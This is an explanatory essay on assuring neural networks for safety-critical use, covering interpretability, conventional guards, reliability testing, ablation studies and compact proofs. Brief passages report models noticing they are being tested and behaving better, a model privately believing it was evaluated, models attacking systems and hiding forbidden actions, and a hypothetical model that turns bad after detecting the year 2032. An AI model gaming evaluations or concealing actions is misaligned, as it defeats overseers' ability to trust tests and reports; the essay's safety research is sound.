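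In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda began with a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had influenced him. Anthropic's researchers had noticed that the model output statements during behavioural tests that it was probably being tested. Good behaviour in such a test proves little if the model behaves well because it detects the test. The researchers therefore suppressed the internal directions that represented the idea of being tested and repeated the tests, and misbehaviour increased somewhat. They needed only a handful of directions to do this, not an account of everything else in the model.

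Some newer tools don't need a list of parts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe activations in ordinary words and another copy to rebuild the activations from the description. If the rebuilt activations are accurate, the description must have carried much of the information. Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true explanations, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

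Anthropic's interpretability team, which had produced much of the work on superposition and dictionaries, also changed course. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritises work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has proved tractable.

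Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the old goal. Recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what they write. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time. Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models are already based on tools of this kind, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

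## The view that the network should be guarded, because it cannot be fully analysed

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge progress in linking concepts to groups of neurons, but doubt that interpretability will soon tell engineers enough to trust a network with people's lives. Such trust requires assurance, by which they mean a justified claim that a system will cause a given harm no more often than a stated rate. Assuring a critical component has traditionally required near-complete understanding of what it does, how and why it does it, and the environment it works in. They consider such understanding infeasible for learned components.

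People who hold this view would therefore trust the network as little as possible. Simpler components, built and checked in the ordinary way, monitor the network and intervene when it is about to cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, which aims to make the network itself good enough through careful training and testing, and they accept that most real systems fall somewhere between the two. Engineers used similar methods before neural networks, when they had to build critical systems around bought-in software of uncertain origin.

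Guarding is attractive for hazard analysis because nobody has to list the ways the network can go wrong. The analyst assumes the network might output anything, and asks whether the guard would catch the dangerous outputs.

### A guard for an unmanned aircraft

Suppose a neural network flies an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a marked block of airspace, or geofence. The hazard is that the aircraft gets too close to the edge to turn back. Bloomfield and Rushby use geofencing as an example of a system that engineers can guard without machine learning. A conventional navigation system reports the position, and a conventional guidance system takes over the controls if necessary.

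The guard's rule comes from physics. An aircraft flying at speed v and banked at an angle φ turns in a circle of radius v² / (g × tan φ), where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is about 160 metres. If the guard takes two seconds to react and bank the aircraft, that adds 60 metres, and an error in the reported position might add another 10. The guard must take over at least 230 metres from the edge. The network doesn't appear in this calculation, so its developers can retrain it without changing the guard, provided the aircraft flies no faster.

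The older methods work on the guard because each of its parts has a job:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation system | Reports an old position | Guard acts too late |
| Stored map | Has the edge in the wrong place | Guard acts too late or too early |
| Takeover switch | Doesn't disconnect the network | Guard's command has no effect |
| Takeover switch | Disconnects the network without cause | Aircraft turns back needlessly |

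A fault tree for "aircraft leaves the geofence" has an AND gate near the top, because the aircraft leaves only if the network steers it towards the edge and the guard fails to turn it round. The analyst then looks for anything that could cause both failures. For example, if the network and the guard use the same satellite receiver, a jammed signal could mislead both.

Leveson's warning about requirements still applies. A wind of 10 metres per second blowing towards the edge of the geofence would carry the aircraft more than 100 metres further, so a guard that took over at 230 metres would be too late even if it worked perfectly. The guard also covers only one hazard, so the network can still steer the aircraft into another aircraft inside the geofence.

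A guard can also weaken after engineers install it. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) works through the example of an aircraft that taxis using learned perception, with a barrier that disengages the perception if the aircraft strays too far from its intended position. Operators might later relax the limit, perhaps because disengagements are a nuisance. The paper recommends that they keep counting failures against the original limit, since otherwise the record would look better simply because the limit had been relaxed.

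### How long a test would have to be

Testing the network for long enough is difficult because the most critical systems must fail so rarely. Catastrophic failures of an airliner must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of all aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10^8 to 10^9 flights of about 90 minutes each, so the required rate is about one failure in a billion hours.

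If a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

P(no failure) = e^(−λt)

To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, a tester needs a run so long that a system failing at that rate would survive it no more than 5% of the time. This means that e^(−λt) must be at most 0.05, which gives

t ≥ ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For λ = 10^−9, the test requires about 3 × 10^9 hours, or some 340,000 years, without failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years to accumulate those hours.

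Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter case, a 10^−9 chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise concluded that testing alone can't establish rates this low.

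Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rate of a real program, which fell as its developers removed bugs. On that trend, the program would reach the required rate once the developers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Less strict reliability targets require far fewer tests. A claim of one failure in 10,000 demands needs only about 30,000 random tests without a failure, and many uses of neural networks don't require a stricter target.

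### What earlier evidence can add

The calculation so far assumes that testers know nothing about the system except the test results. Normally they know how its developers designed and checked it, and Bayesian statistics can take this into account. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, studied a version that asks for very little prior knowledge. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. Of all the beliefs consistent with that statement, the method uses the one that leads to the most cautious conclusion. For a test with no failures, the amount of testing needed to be 95% sure that the rate is below p is approximately

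n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, the ordinary method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs 69 million, while one who starts out 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

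This does shorten the testing, but not enough to make it practical for a rate of one failure in a billion hours. With p = 10^−9 and a target 100 times lower in the same formula, an assessor with 90% confidence still needs 750 million hours, or about 86,000 years. An assessor who is already 94% confident needs 22,000 years of testing to gain one more percentage point. At these failure rates, nearly all of the assessor's confidence has to come from evidence gathered before the testing.

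The problem is more manageable if the initial testing has to justify only a short period of use. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, someone who is 95% confident that a system has no relevant faults, and then sees it run for n hours without failing, can expect about another 10n hours without failure. A small fleet might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to justify flying that year, and the record from that year would help to justify the next. They concede that early users bear more risk than later ones.

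But the method assumes a good chance that the system has no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that this assumption may be reasonable for a reactor's protection software but not for self-driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning. Evidence about the development process, such as a process FMEA, doesn't change that. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on the car's simpler safety subsystems, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, so the Bayesian reply supports using guards.

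Retraining also creates a need for more test driving. Suppose an old version of the car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the developers are 99% sure that a new version is at least as safe. In the calculations by Zhao and colleagues, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the developers are only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. This is because the assessor had strong prior confidence in the old version, but has only a weaker belief about how the new one compares with it.

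Any argument from earlier evidence may also be wrong. In Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, the bound on the risk in early use is

(confidence in the claim × claimed rate) + (doubt × worst plausible rate)

An assessor who is 99% sure of a failure rate of 10^−9, but thinks it could be as high as 10^−3 if the claim is wrong, should work with a figure of about 10^−5. The 1% of doubt accounts for nearly all of that figure, so lowering the claimed rate would barely change it. This applies to a guard as much as to a network. Strigini (2025) notes that scheduled air travel is still remarkably safe. This is presumably because the worst case is rarely so bad and the industry investigates its near misses.

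### A guard that might be perfect

A guard seems to make the impossible test unnecessary. If the network would steer the aircraft out of the geofence once in 10,000 hours, and the guard misses one such event in 100,000, the aircraft leaves the geofence once in a billion hours. Testers could establish the network's failure rate and the guard's failure rate separately.

The failure probabilities of the network and the guard can be multiplied only if the guard is no more likely to fail when the network does. Some situations are hard enough that both fail. Butler and Finelli argue that engineers are not justified in assuming independence even for two separately written programs, and that no feasible experiment could confirm it at such low failure rates.

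There is a better argument if the guard is simple enough that it may contain no faults. Whether a fault exists in the guard's software is a fixed fact, so it doesn't become more likely in the situations that confuse the network. An analyst can then assume the worst, that a faulty guard misses every event, and still multiply:

chance that both fail ≤ chance that the network fails × chance that the guard has a fault

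If the network fails once in 10,000 hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the guard's software has any fault, then failures get past the guard at most once in 10 million hours. Hardware failures need separate figures, and both numbers can still be wrong for the same reason, for instance if both teams forgot about wind. But Bloomfield and Rushby are right to think that a possibly perfect guard supports much stronger claims than one that is merely reliable.

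Formal proof is the best way to raise the chance that the guard has no faults. It used to take a great deal of work even for conventional software, and verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. Language models can now write many of the proofs, which leaves much less work for people.

Engineers would want a proof that a geofence guard always takes over in time, and someone would have to specify what "in time" means, allowing for wind. This is realistic for such a simple program, and the case for relying on conventional code for safety grows stronger as proofs take less work.

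### What standards ask of learned components

Certification rules were developed for components that somebody specified. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Overarching Properties, a proposed basis for certifying civil aircraft in the United States. Developers have to show that the specification captures what the system is meant to do, that the implementation meets the specification, and that any part of the implementation not derived from the requirements does no unacceptable harm. The last condition is meant for things like unused functions in a software library, but in a neural network it would cover nearly every weight.

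Salako and Muhammad (2026) report in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that the road vehicle standard ISO/PAS 8800 tailors and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI, and gives guidance on building a convincing safety argument for AI-based systems in a vehicle. UL 4600, another road vehicle standard, provides a structure for examining the evidence behind such arguments. It also has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during use that give early warning that an assumption has failed. For example, if a car is supposed to stay a metre away from pedestrians, its makers would count how often it comes closer. For unmanned aircraft, the industry guideline F3269-17 endorses conventional guards around complex functions.

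The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study of uses such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, contrasts the 97% accuracy of the best image classifier on a standard benchmark with the error rate of 10^−9 that safety-critical systems commonly require. It concludes that existing machine learning methods can't close this gap by themselves. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark counts errors per image, including harmless confusions between similar objects, while the safety requirement is normally a rate of dangerous failures. Still, nobody would expect more training to cut the error rate by a factor of 30 million.

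The National Academies want engineers to design systems that are safer than their learned parts, for example by adding radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) for when camera-based recognition fails. They also want networks that can tell when an input is outside their competence, so that the system can fall back on something else. This would be useful, but a network's estimate of its own uncertainty is another learned output that someone would have to assure. The study calls for new standards and testing methods, and calls the work of the ISO/IEC committee on AI an important first step.

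### Guards that have to recognise danger

A guard for the braking network could be a single line of code that brakes whenever the speed minus the distance, s − d, is at least 0.2. It would catch the failure at speed 1 and distance 0.7, and every other one like it, leaving the network with little to do. Such a simple guard is possible only because the distance to the obstacle is already given. On a real road, the hard part is deciding what counts as an obstacle, which is usually why the car has a neural network.

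Bloomfield and Rushby think the main difficulty with their approach is how the guard should sense the road. If it relies on the network's picture of the road, it can't protect a pedestrian whom the network has missed. If it has its own conventional sensing, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking, they think engineers can assure it, but it will be crude. The network might correctly recognise an empty cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the guard detects only an object and brakes hard. Such a guard also protects against few kinds of crash. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that automatic emergency braking helped somewhat with rear-end collisions, but not at all when another car crossed the vehicle's path at an intersection.

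A crude guard can sometimes do better than the network it guards because its task is simpler. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that treated every solid object as an obstacle would not have had to classify her.

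Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose layers, as in a nuclear power station. There, one system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a third, which engineers have assured to a very high standard, shuts it down if the others fail. In a car, the middle layer could be a second learned system with different sensors. Engineers could not assure it to a high standard, but it would only need to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate.

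Even measuring how well a guard works is hard. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either allows or overrides a self-driving car's plan. When it overrides the plan and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened. They also need to record the type of each error, because four errors in 50,000 decisions could be four needless stops or four missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that without this information, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

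All these guards rely on a definition of danger. Two aircraft are too close when the distance between them, which radar can measure, falls below a set minimum. An open-ended conversation has no such minimum. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a language model asked to rewrite a text. It could be helping someone write in a second language or helping a student plagiarise, and the words on the screen may be identical. A guard would need information about the person and their purpose, which no sensor provides.

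Developers can train safeguards into the model, but these rely on the model's own interpretation of the situation, so they share its mistakes. They can also use a second model as an external guard, or monitors that read the first model's activations, but these are learned components too. Bloomfield and Rushby rate an external guard as weakly assured at best, and safeguards inside the model as not assurable. They argue partly that language models have no model of the world, a claim that now looks too strong given experiments like the one that replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California. The objection to guarding conversations doesn't depend on this claim, because a conventional program that checks the model's words doesn't understand the world, even if the model does.

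The problem is smaller when a program can check the output. For example, when a language model writes a proof about software, a conventional proof checker can accept or reject each step. People can then rely on the proof without understanding or trusting the model, once they have made sure that the proved property is the one they wanted. Narrowing the task also helps. An application that gives medical advice doesn't need to discuss chemical weapons, so its developers can block the subject. But they can't write a similar rule to check whether the advice is right for the patient who asked.

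## Do analyses of a network's parts add up to an analysis of the whole?

A guard works only where a fairly simple program can recognise danger. Otherwise, someone has to analyse the network itself, and most proposals start with its parts. Leveson and Thomas hold that separate analyses of the parts can be combined reliably if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the whole, have no feedback between them, and interact in ways that analysts can examine two at a time. They were thinking of aircraft and power plants, but researchers can test most of these assumptions directly in a neural network by removing parts (ablation).

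### Later layers that make up for a missing one

If a network's layers worked independently, ablating one would remove exactly that layer's contribution from the output. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this on a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it had produced for other prompts.

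They measured the direct and total effects of each layer. The direct effect is how much the layer's output raises the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is removed, including the effect of any resulting changes in later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though it ought to be at least as large because removing a layer also disrupts the input to every later layer.

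The reason was that later layers changed their output. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute much more than before. Some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in that score. Earlier researchers had suspected that such compensation comes from dropout, a training method that switches parts off at random, but this model was trained without dropout.

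An FMEA of the layers would therefore underrate many of them, just as it would list the failure of either of two batteries as harmless. But the changes were fairly orderly. The other attention layers hardly changed, except for the one that compensated, and at layer 23 the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation.

The pattern is less consistent on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. They found compensation in every model, but the amount varied widely between prompts and was sometimes larger than the effect of losing the head. Part of the compensation was a side effect of LayerNorm, which rescales activations to a standard size and can therefore enlarge the remaining contributions when one is removed.

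### Backups that look like idle parts

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute heavily to this prediction. In the intact model, the right name scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing all three heads lowers this margin only to 2.29, because eight other heads roughly triple their contribution. Removing the three heads and their eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

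Gong and colleagues also proved that a backup can be impossible to recognise while the network is intact. Suppose a network computes

y = a + ReLU(b − a)

which is the larger of a and b, and suppose both are 1. Removing a leaves y at 1, and so does removing b, but removing both gives 0. An analyst who removed only b would get the same result as for a part connected to nothing.

Their remedy is to measure each part's effect twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main parts, and look for effects that grew. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 at picking out the eight known backups, while the best method that used only the intact network scored 0.67. The growth in a part's effect includes its interactions with every combination of the removed parts, so the analyst doesn't have to test those combinations separately.

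This does save work, but the analyst must already know which parts to remove. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 487,344 sets of three, and researchers had already studied this circuit for years. When Gong and colleagues compared their scores with measured compensation in other circuits and prompts, the two agreed in direction in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

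### Compensation as a fixed coupling

This compensation may just be the network's normal operation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that nothing switches on when a part is removed. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to an answer's score, and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of what the first adds. The score is 5 − 2 = 3. Removing the first neuron brings it to 0, a loss of 3 instead of 5. The second neuron is still following the same rule, but someone who expected a loss of 5 would say that the network had repaired 2.

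They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers changed their signal in steps, from normal strength through neutral to the value for the opposite verdict. A backup that switches on would stay flat and then rise. They mostly found straight lines:

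contribution of a later part = own + γ × λ

Here λ is the strength of the core signal, from 1 (normal) to −1 (opposite), "own" is what the part contributes when the signal is neutral, and γ is a fixed number for each part. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and for 52 of those it was negative, which means they work against the core neurons all the time. Lines fitted to the results at three signal strengths predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of each part's range. The researchers could also partly predict the size of γ from the weights, without running the model.

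This supports part-by-part analysis. The parts aren't independent, but an analyst can account for the dependence between them when it is linear. However, the evidence covers only one task and one word of output, and the dependence is linear only within the normal range of the signal. In models with two core neurons, a small change to both also moved the later parts by more than the sum of the two separate changes, so some interaction remained.

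### When a part's effect depends on the other parts

A neuron's formula is fixed, but its effect on the output can depend on the other neurons. In the braking network at speed 1 and distance 0.7, removing h2 makes the vehicle brake, unless h1 has also failed.

In activation patching, one of the main tools of interpretability research, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies one part's activation from one run into the other, and attributes any change in the output to that part. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the measured change also includes interactions, or how much the part's effect depends on what the other parts are doing. In the GPT-2 circuit that chooses between Mary and John, these interactions caused patching to miss some parts and overstate the importance of others.

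The same proof shows that the interactions grow with the difference between the original activation and the copied one, and that they almost vanish where the network behaves nearly linearly between the two. A small change is therefore easier to interpret than a deletion, but safety engineers often need to know about large departures from normal.

### Feedback when a model writes or acts

A single run of an ordinary network involves no feedback, but a language model runs many times to write an answer. Each run produces one token, which a program adds to the text the model reads on the next run. If the model is an agent, its output may also trigger a command or change a file, and the model then reads the result.

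Most of the experiments in this section cover a single token. An attribution graph also covers only one, so a 500-token answer would need 500 graphs, each taking the preceding text as given. The model feeds each token back in as input, and in principle an analyst can remove this loop by treating the 500 runs as one network 500 times as deep. But worst-case bounds grow quickly with depth, and an agent's loop also passes through websites and people, so it can't be written as one network with known weights.

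*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes silencing more and more neurons in two models that answer questions about images. At first the models' answers contained stray, meaningless words, but the models kept most of their ability to understand. Past a threshold, both collapsed completely. The paper plausibly attributes this to feedback, with errors building up as a model reads its own faulty output. But feedback isn't necessary for a collapse, because models also collapse when they only have to predict the next word of a text that people wrote, a test that never feeds their own output back to them.

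### Four neurons that matter only together

A network with a billion weights has about 5 × 10^17 pairs of weights (10^9 × (10^9 − 1) / 2). Testing them all at a thousand pairs a second would take about 16 million years. Those tests still wouldn't cover larger groups, including about 1.7 × 10^26 groups of three.

Larger groups can matter a great deal. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, identified four neurons in the language model Llama-3.2-1B and silenced them in every possible combination. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens among which the model is undecided at each step:

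| Neurons silenced | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one of the four | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

Measuring each neuron and every pair, and combining the results in the usual way, gives a predicted perplexity of about 23 for all four neurons together. Adding the measurements for groups of three raises the prediction to about 34. The true perplexity is higher than the roughly 128,000 that would result from choosing tokens at random from the model's vocabulary. This is the clearest evidence that examining interactions two at a time can fail in a neural network.

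Qin and colleagues added noise to one short text, ranked neurons by how strongly they reacted, and silenced them from the top of the list until the model collapsed. This way, they could find a dangerous combination without searching through all the groups of four neurons, of which this model has about 6 × 10^29. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, they had to silence between 3 and 45 neurons to cause a collapse. But because this search starts with neurons that react strongly to noise and looks for a total collapse, it would probably miss four weakly reacting neurons whose joint failure made a vehicle overlook only cyclists at night.

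### One weight that ruins a language model

Some parts are critical by themselves. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero. The model's average score on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81% probability. Without that weight, its most likely next word was "the", at 9%. When the researchers instead removed 7,000 other unusually large weights at once, the average score fell by less than one point.

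Such a weight is called a super weight. It sits in an early layer and produces one enormous activation, which later layers carry forward unchanged whatever the prompt. Among other effects, this activation lowers the probability of common words such as "the". Restoring the activation by hand after the weight was removed recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight also acts in other ways.

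Finding super weights takes little computation. Yu and colleagues ran one prompt through each model, looked for spikes in the activations and traced them to the weights that caused them. They found at most six in any model they examined. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar weights in models that use only some of their parts for each token. Removing these weights led to repetitive and uninformative text.

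Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models at the positions Yu and colleagues published. They also tested whether the spikes depend on the prompt, and in one model the same nine positions produced the largest spikes for all 1,000 passages. But in five other models, setting the two largest weights to zero made no measurable difference, so size alone doesn't identify the critical weights.

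One of those five models was Llama-3.2-1B, which collapses when four particular neurons fail together. Someone who had tested only its largest weights would have wrongly concluded that it had no such weakness.

The super weight is a success for FMEA. Its row in the table lists an exact location, a severe effect and an obvious countermeasure, which is to store that number in protected memory. The super weight also shows that a network with billions of weights doesn't always compensate for the loss of one, and that a long parts list can still be useful, since a search can go straight to the rows that matter most.

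Removing a super weight makes a model produce gibberish, which is easy to notice, but it reveals little about how the intact model behaves. The weight is necessary for almost everything the model writes, good and bad, so finding it doesn't help an analyst predict when the model will give dangerous advice.

Engineers also can't use a list of critical weights to decide what to adjust. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 to 8,192 weights they ranked highest and kept the rest fixed. Accuracy on a set of four-choice questions fell from 61% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%, though they ran this comparison only once.

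### Turning an explanation into a proof

Ablation shows what happens when part of a network is missing, but it doesn't directly test whether understanding the parts makes it feasible to analyse the intact network on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure this. If people understand how a network works, they should be able to prove how accurate it is with far less computation than running it on every input would take.

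Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head, no ordinary neurons, and 8,320 weights. A computer can try all 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average.

The researchers found that the models do this with an attention head that attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 52 gets about 12 times as much as 50. The order of the numbers has almost no effect.

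Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies, which differ in how much of it they use. One strategy tries every input and uses none of the explanation. Another uses the fact that the head adds up a separate contribution from each number. For the input 50, 10, 20, 5, for example, the margin by which the right answer wins is the average of the margins for 50, 10, 10, 5 and 50, 20, 20, 5, ignoring the order of the numbers and a positive scaling factor. If the model is right on both of those inputs, it must also be right on the original one, so the proof has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. They call this proof cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

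The other 100 strategies are shorter still. For example, they group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about the whole group, or they replace a matrix (a grid of weights) with its strongest single pattern and bound the remainder. The table shows how much accuracy some of the proofs could guarantee:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
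| Try every input | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Shorter than cubic | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of worst cases | 2^21 (2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof separately analyses which numbers the head attends to, what the head copies, and what bypasses the head on its way to the output. It needs about 4 million times less computation than trying every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points below the accuracy found that way. In this network, analyses of the parts do add up to a strong conclusion about the whole.

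The shorter proofs lose much more. Part of the loss comes from assuming the worst case for each quantity separately, as with the intervals for h1 and h2 in the braking network. One refinement splits a quantity that varies little into its average and a small remainder, then uses the exact average and assumes the worst case only for the remainder. This refinement accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2%.

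Better understanding also gave better proofs. Some strategies assume that a single pattern explains how the head distributes its attention. Across the 151 models, the closer this assumption was to the truth, the more the proofs tended to guarantee, without being longer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) suggests using compact proofs to grade explanations of any network. The grade would reflect both accuracy and simplicity, because a wrong explanation gives a weak guarantee and a complicated one gives a long proof.

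### Small errors that nobody can explain

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found is what they call structureless noise. The matrix that controls the head's attention is the product of four smaller matrices. Replacing that product with its strongest pattern leaves only a small error. Simplifying each of the four matrices before multiplying them takes less computation, but each then has its own small error, and nobody knows how the four errors combine. A proof therefore has to allow for the worst combination. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too loose for the proof to guarantee anything useful.

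A simpler sum shows why this happens. If 10,000 errors each have size 1 and random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 100. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the total is 10,000. To rule out the worst case, someone has to either explain why the errors cancel or add them all up. Adding them up takes the computation that the short proof was supposed to avoid.

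Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why the errors cancel. If they are right, a person could correctly understand what a network does and still be unable to turn that understanding into a short proof. That would be a serious problem for enumerative safety, and it appeared in a model with only one layer and fewer weights than the aircraft collision networks, whereas large language models have dozens of layers.

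### Estimates from the weights, without proof

One response, which Gross and colleagues suggested, is to estimate what typically happens instead of proving worst-case bounds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has made this its main line of research. ARC's target, set out in *Competing with sampling*, is that an explanation of a network should make it possible to estimate the network's average output at least as well as running it on random inputs does.

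The basic method is to treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason not to. For the braking network, suppose every speed and distance for which the vehicle must brake is equally likely. An analyst can work out how often h1 and h2 each take various values, then combine the two as if they were unrelated. This gives an estimate that the vehicle fails to brake in 11% of cases, while the true figure is 14%. The estimate is too low because h1 and h2 depend on the same two readings, but it is far more informative than the intervals, which showed only that the vehicle might fail somewhere.

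The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a much more refined version for networks of ordinary neurons with random weights. The method starts by assuming that the activations in each layer follow a bell curve, then tracks the most important departures from it from one layer to the next. It never runs the network on an input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat random testing over a very wide range of computing budgets, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic to reach the same accuracy. (It was often slower in practice, because the researchers hadn't tuned the program for real hardware.)

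The advantage of ARC's method was even larger for rare events. A million random tests reveal very little about an event that happens once in 100 million runs. ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities that low to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as the tests would need.

Estimating a network's failure rate from its weights would be valuable for the very low rates that safety engineers care about. Rare failures may also become common when conditions change. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025), a researcher at ARC, gave the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests in earlier years might never trigger the bad behaviour, but an estimate based on the weights could in principle reveal it.

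The method doesn't yet work on trained networks, the kind people use. Training creates specific dependencies between neurons, and the method leaves out these departures from the bell curve. ARC's researchers think the estimator will need extra "advice" about which dependencies to follow, updated at every step of training, and they expect this to be much harder than their work so far. ARC's executive director calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

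Even a good estimate can miss a hazard, because two neurons that an analyst has treated as unrelated might be active together in the situation that causes an accident. Random testing also misses whatever the sample leaves out, so an estimate doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having.

### Results that would change minds

Sceptics of the part-by-part view should change their minds if a complete account of a useful network predicted its failures better than testing did. To test this on a pedestrian detector, one team would write down what the parts do and how they combine, then use this account to predict which kinds of new image the detector will fail on. Another team would spend the same amount on ordinary testing. The account would have to identify failures that the testers missed, without raising many false alarms. The neuron descriptions of Tigges and colleagues predict when neurons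 are active, which is a start, but still far from predicting when a model is wrong.

An ARC-style estimate that beat random testing on a trained network would also count, even if no person could understand the explanation behind it. Evidence that the straight-line relationships found by Ahmad and colleagues hold across many tasks and for many parts at once would count too, because combining the parts would then be mostly arithmetic.

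To test the sceptics' view, researchers could train a network to fail dangerously through the joint action of many parts, each of which has a correct and harmless description. If capable teams with a full list of parts kept missing such faults, that would support the sceptics, because the list would be giving false assurance. Researchers could also apply compact proofs to larger and larger networks whose workings they understand, and see whether even the most efficient useful proof comes to need almost as much computation as trying every input.

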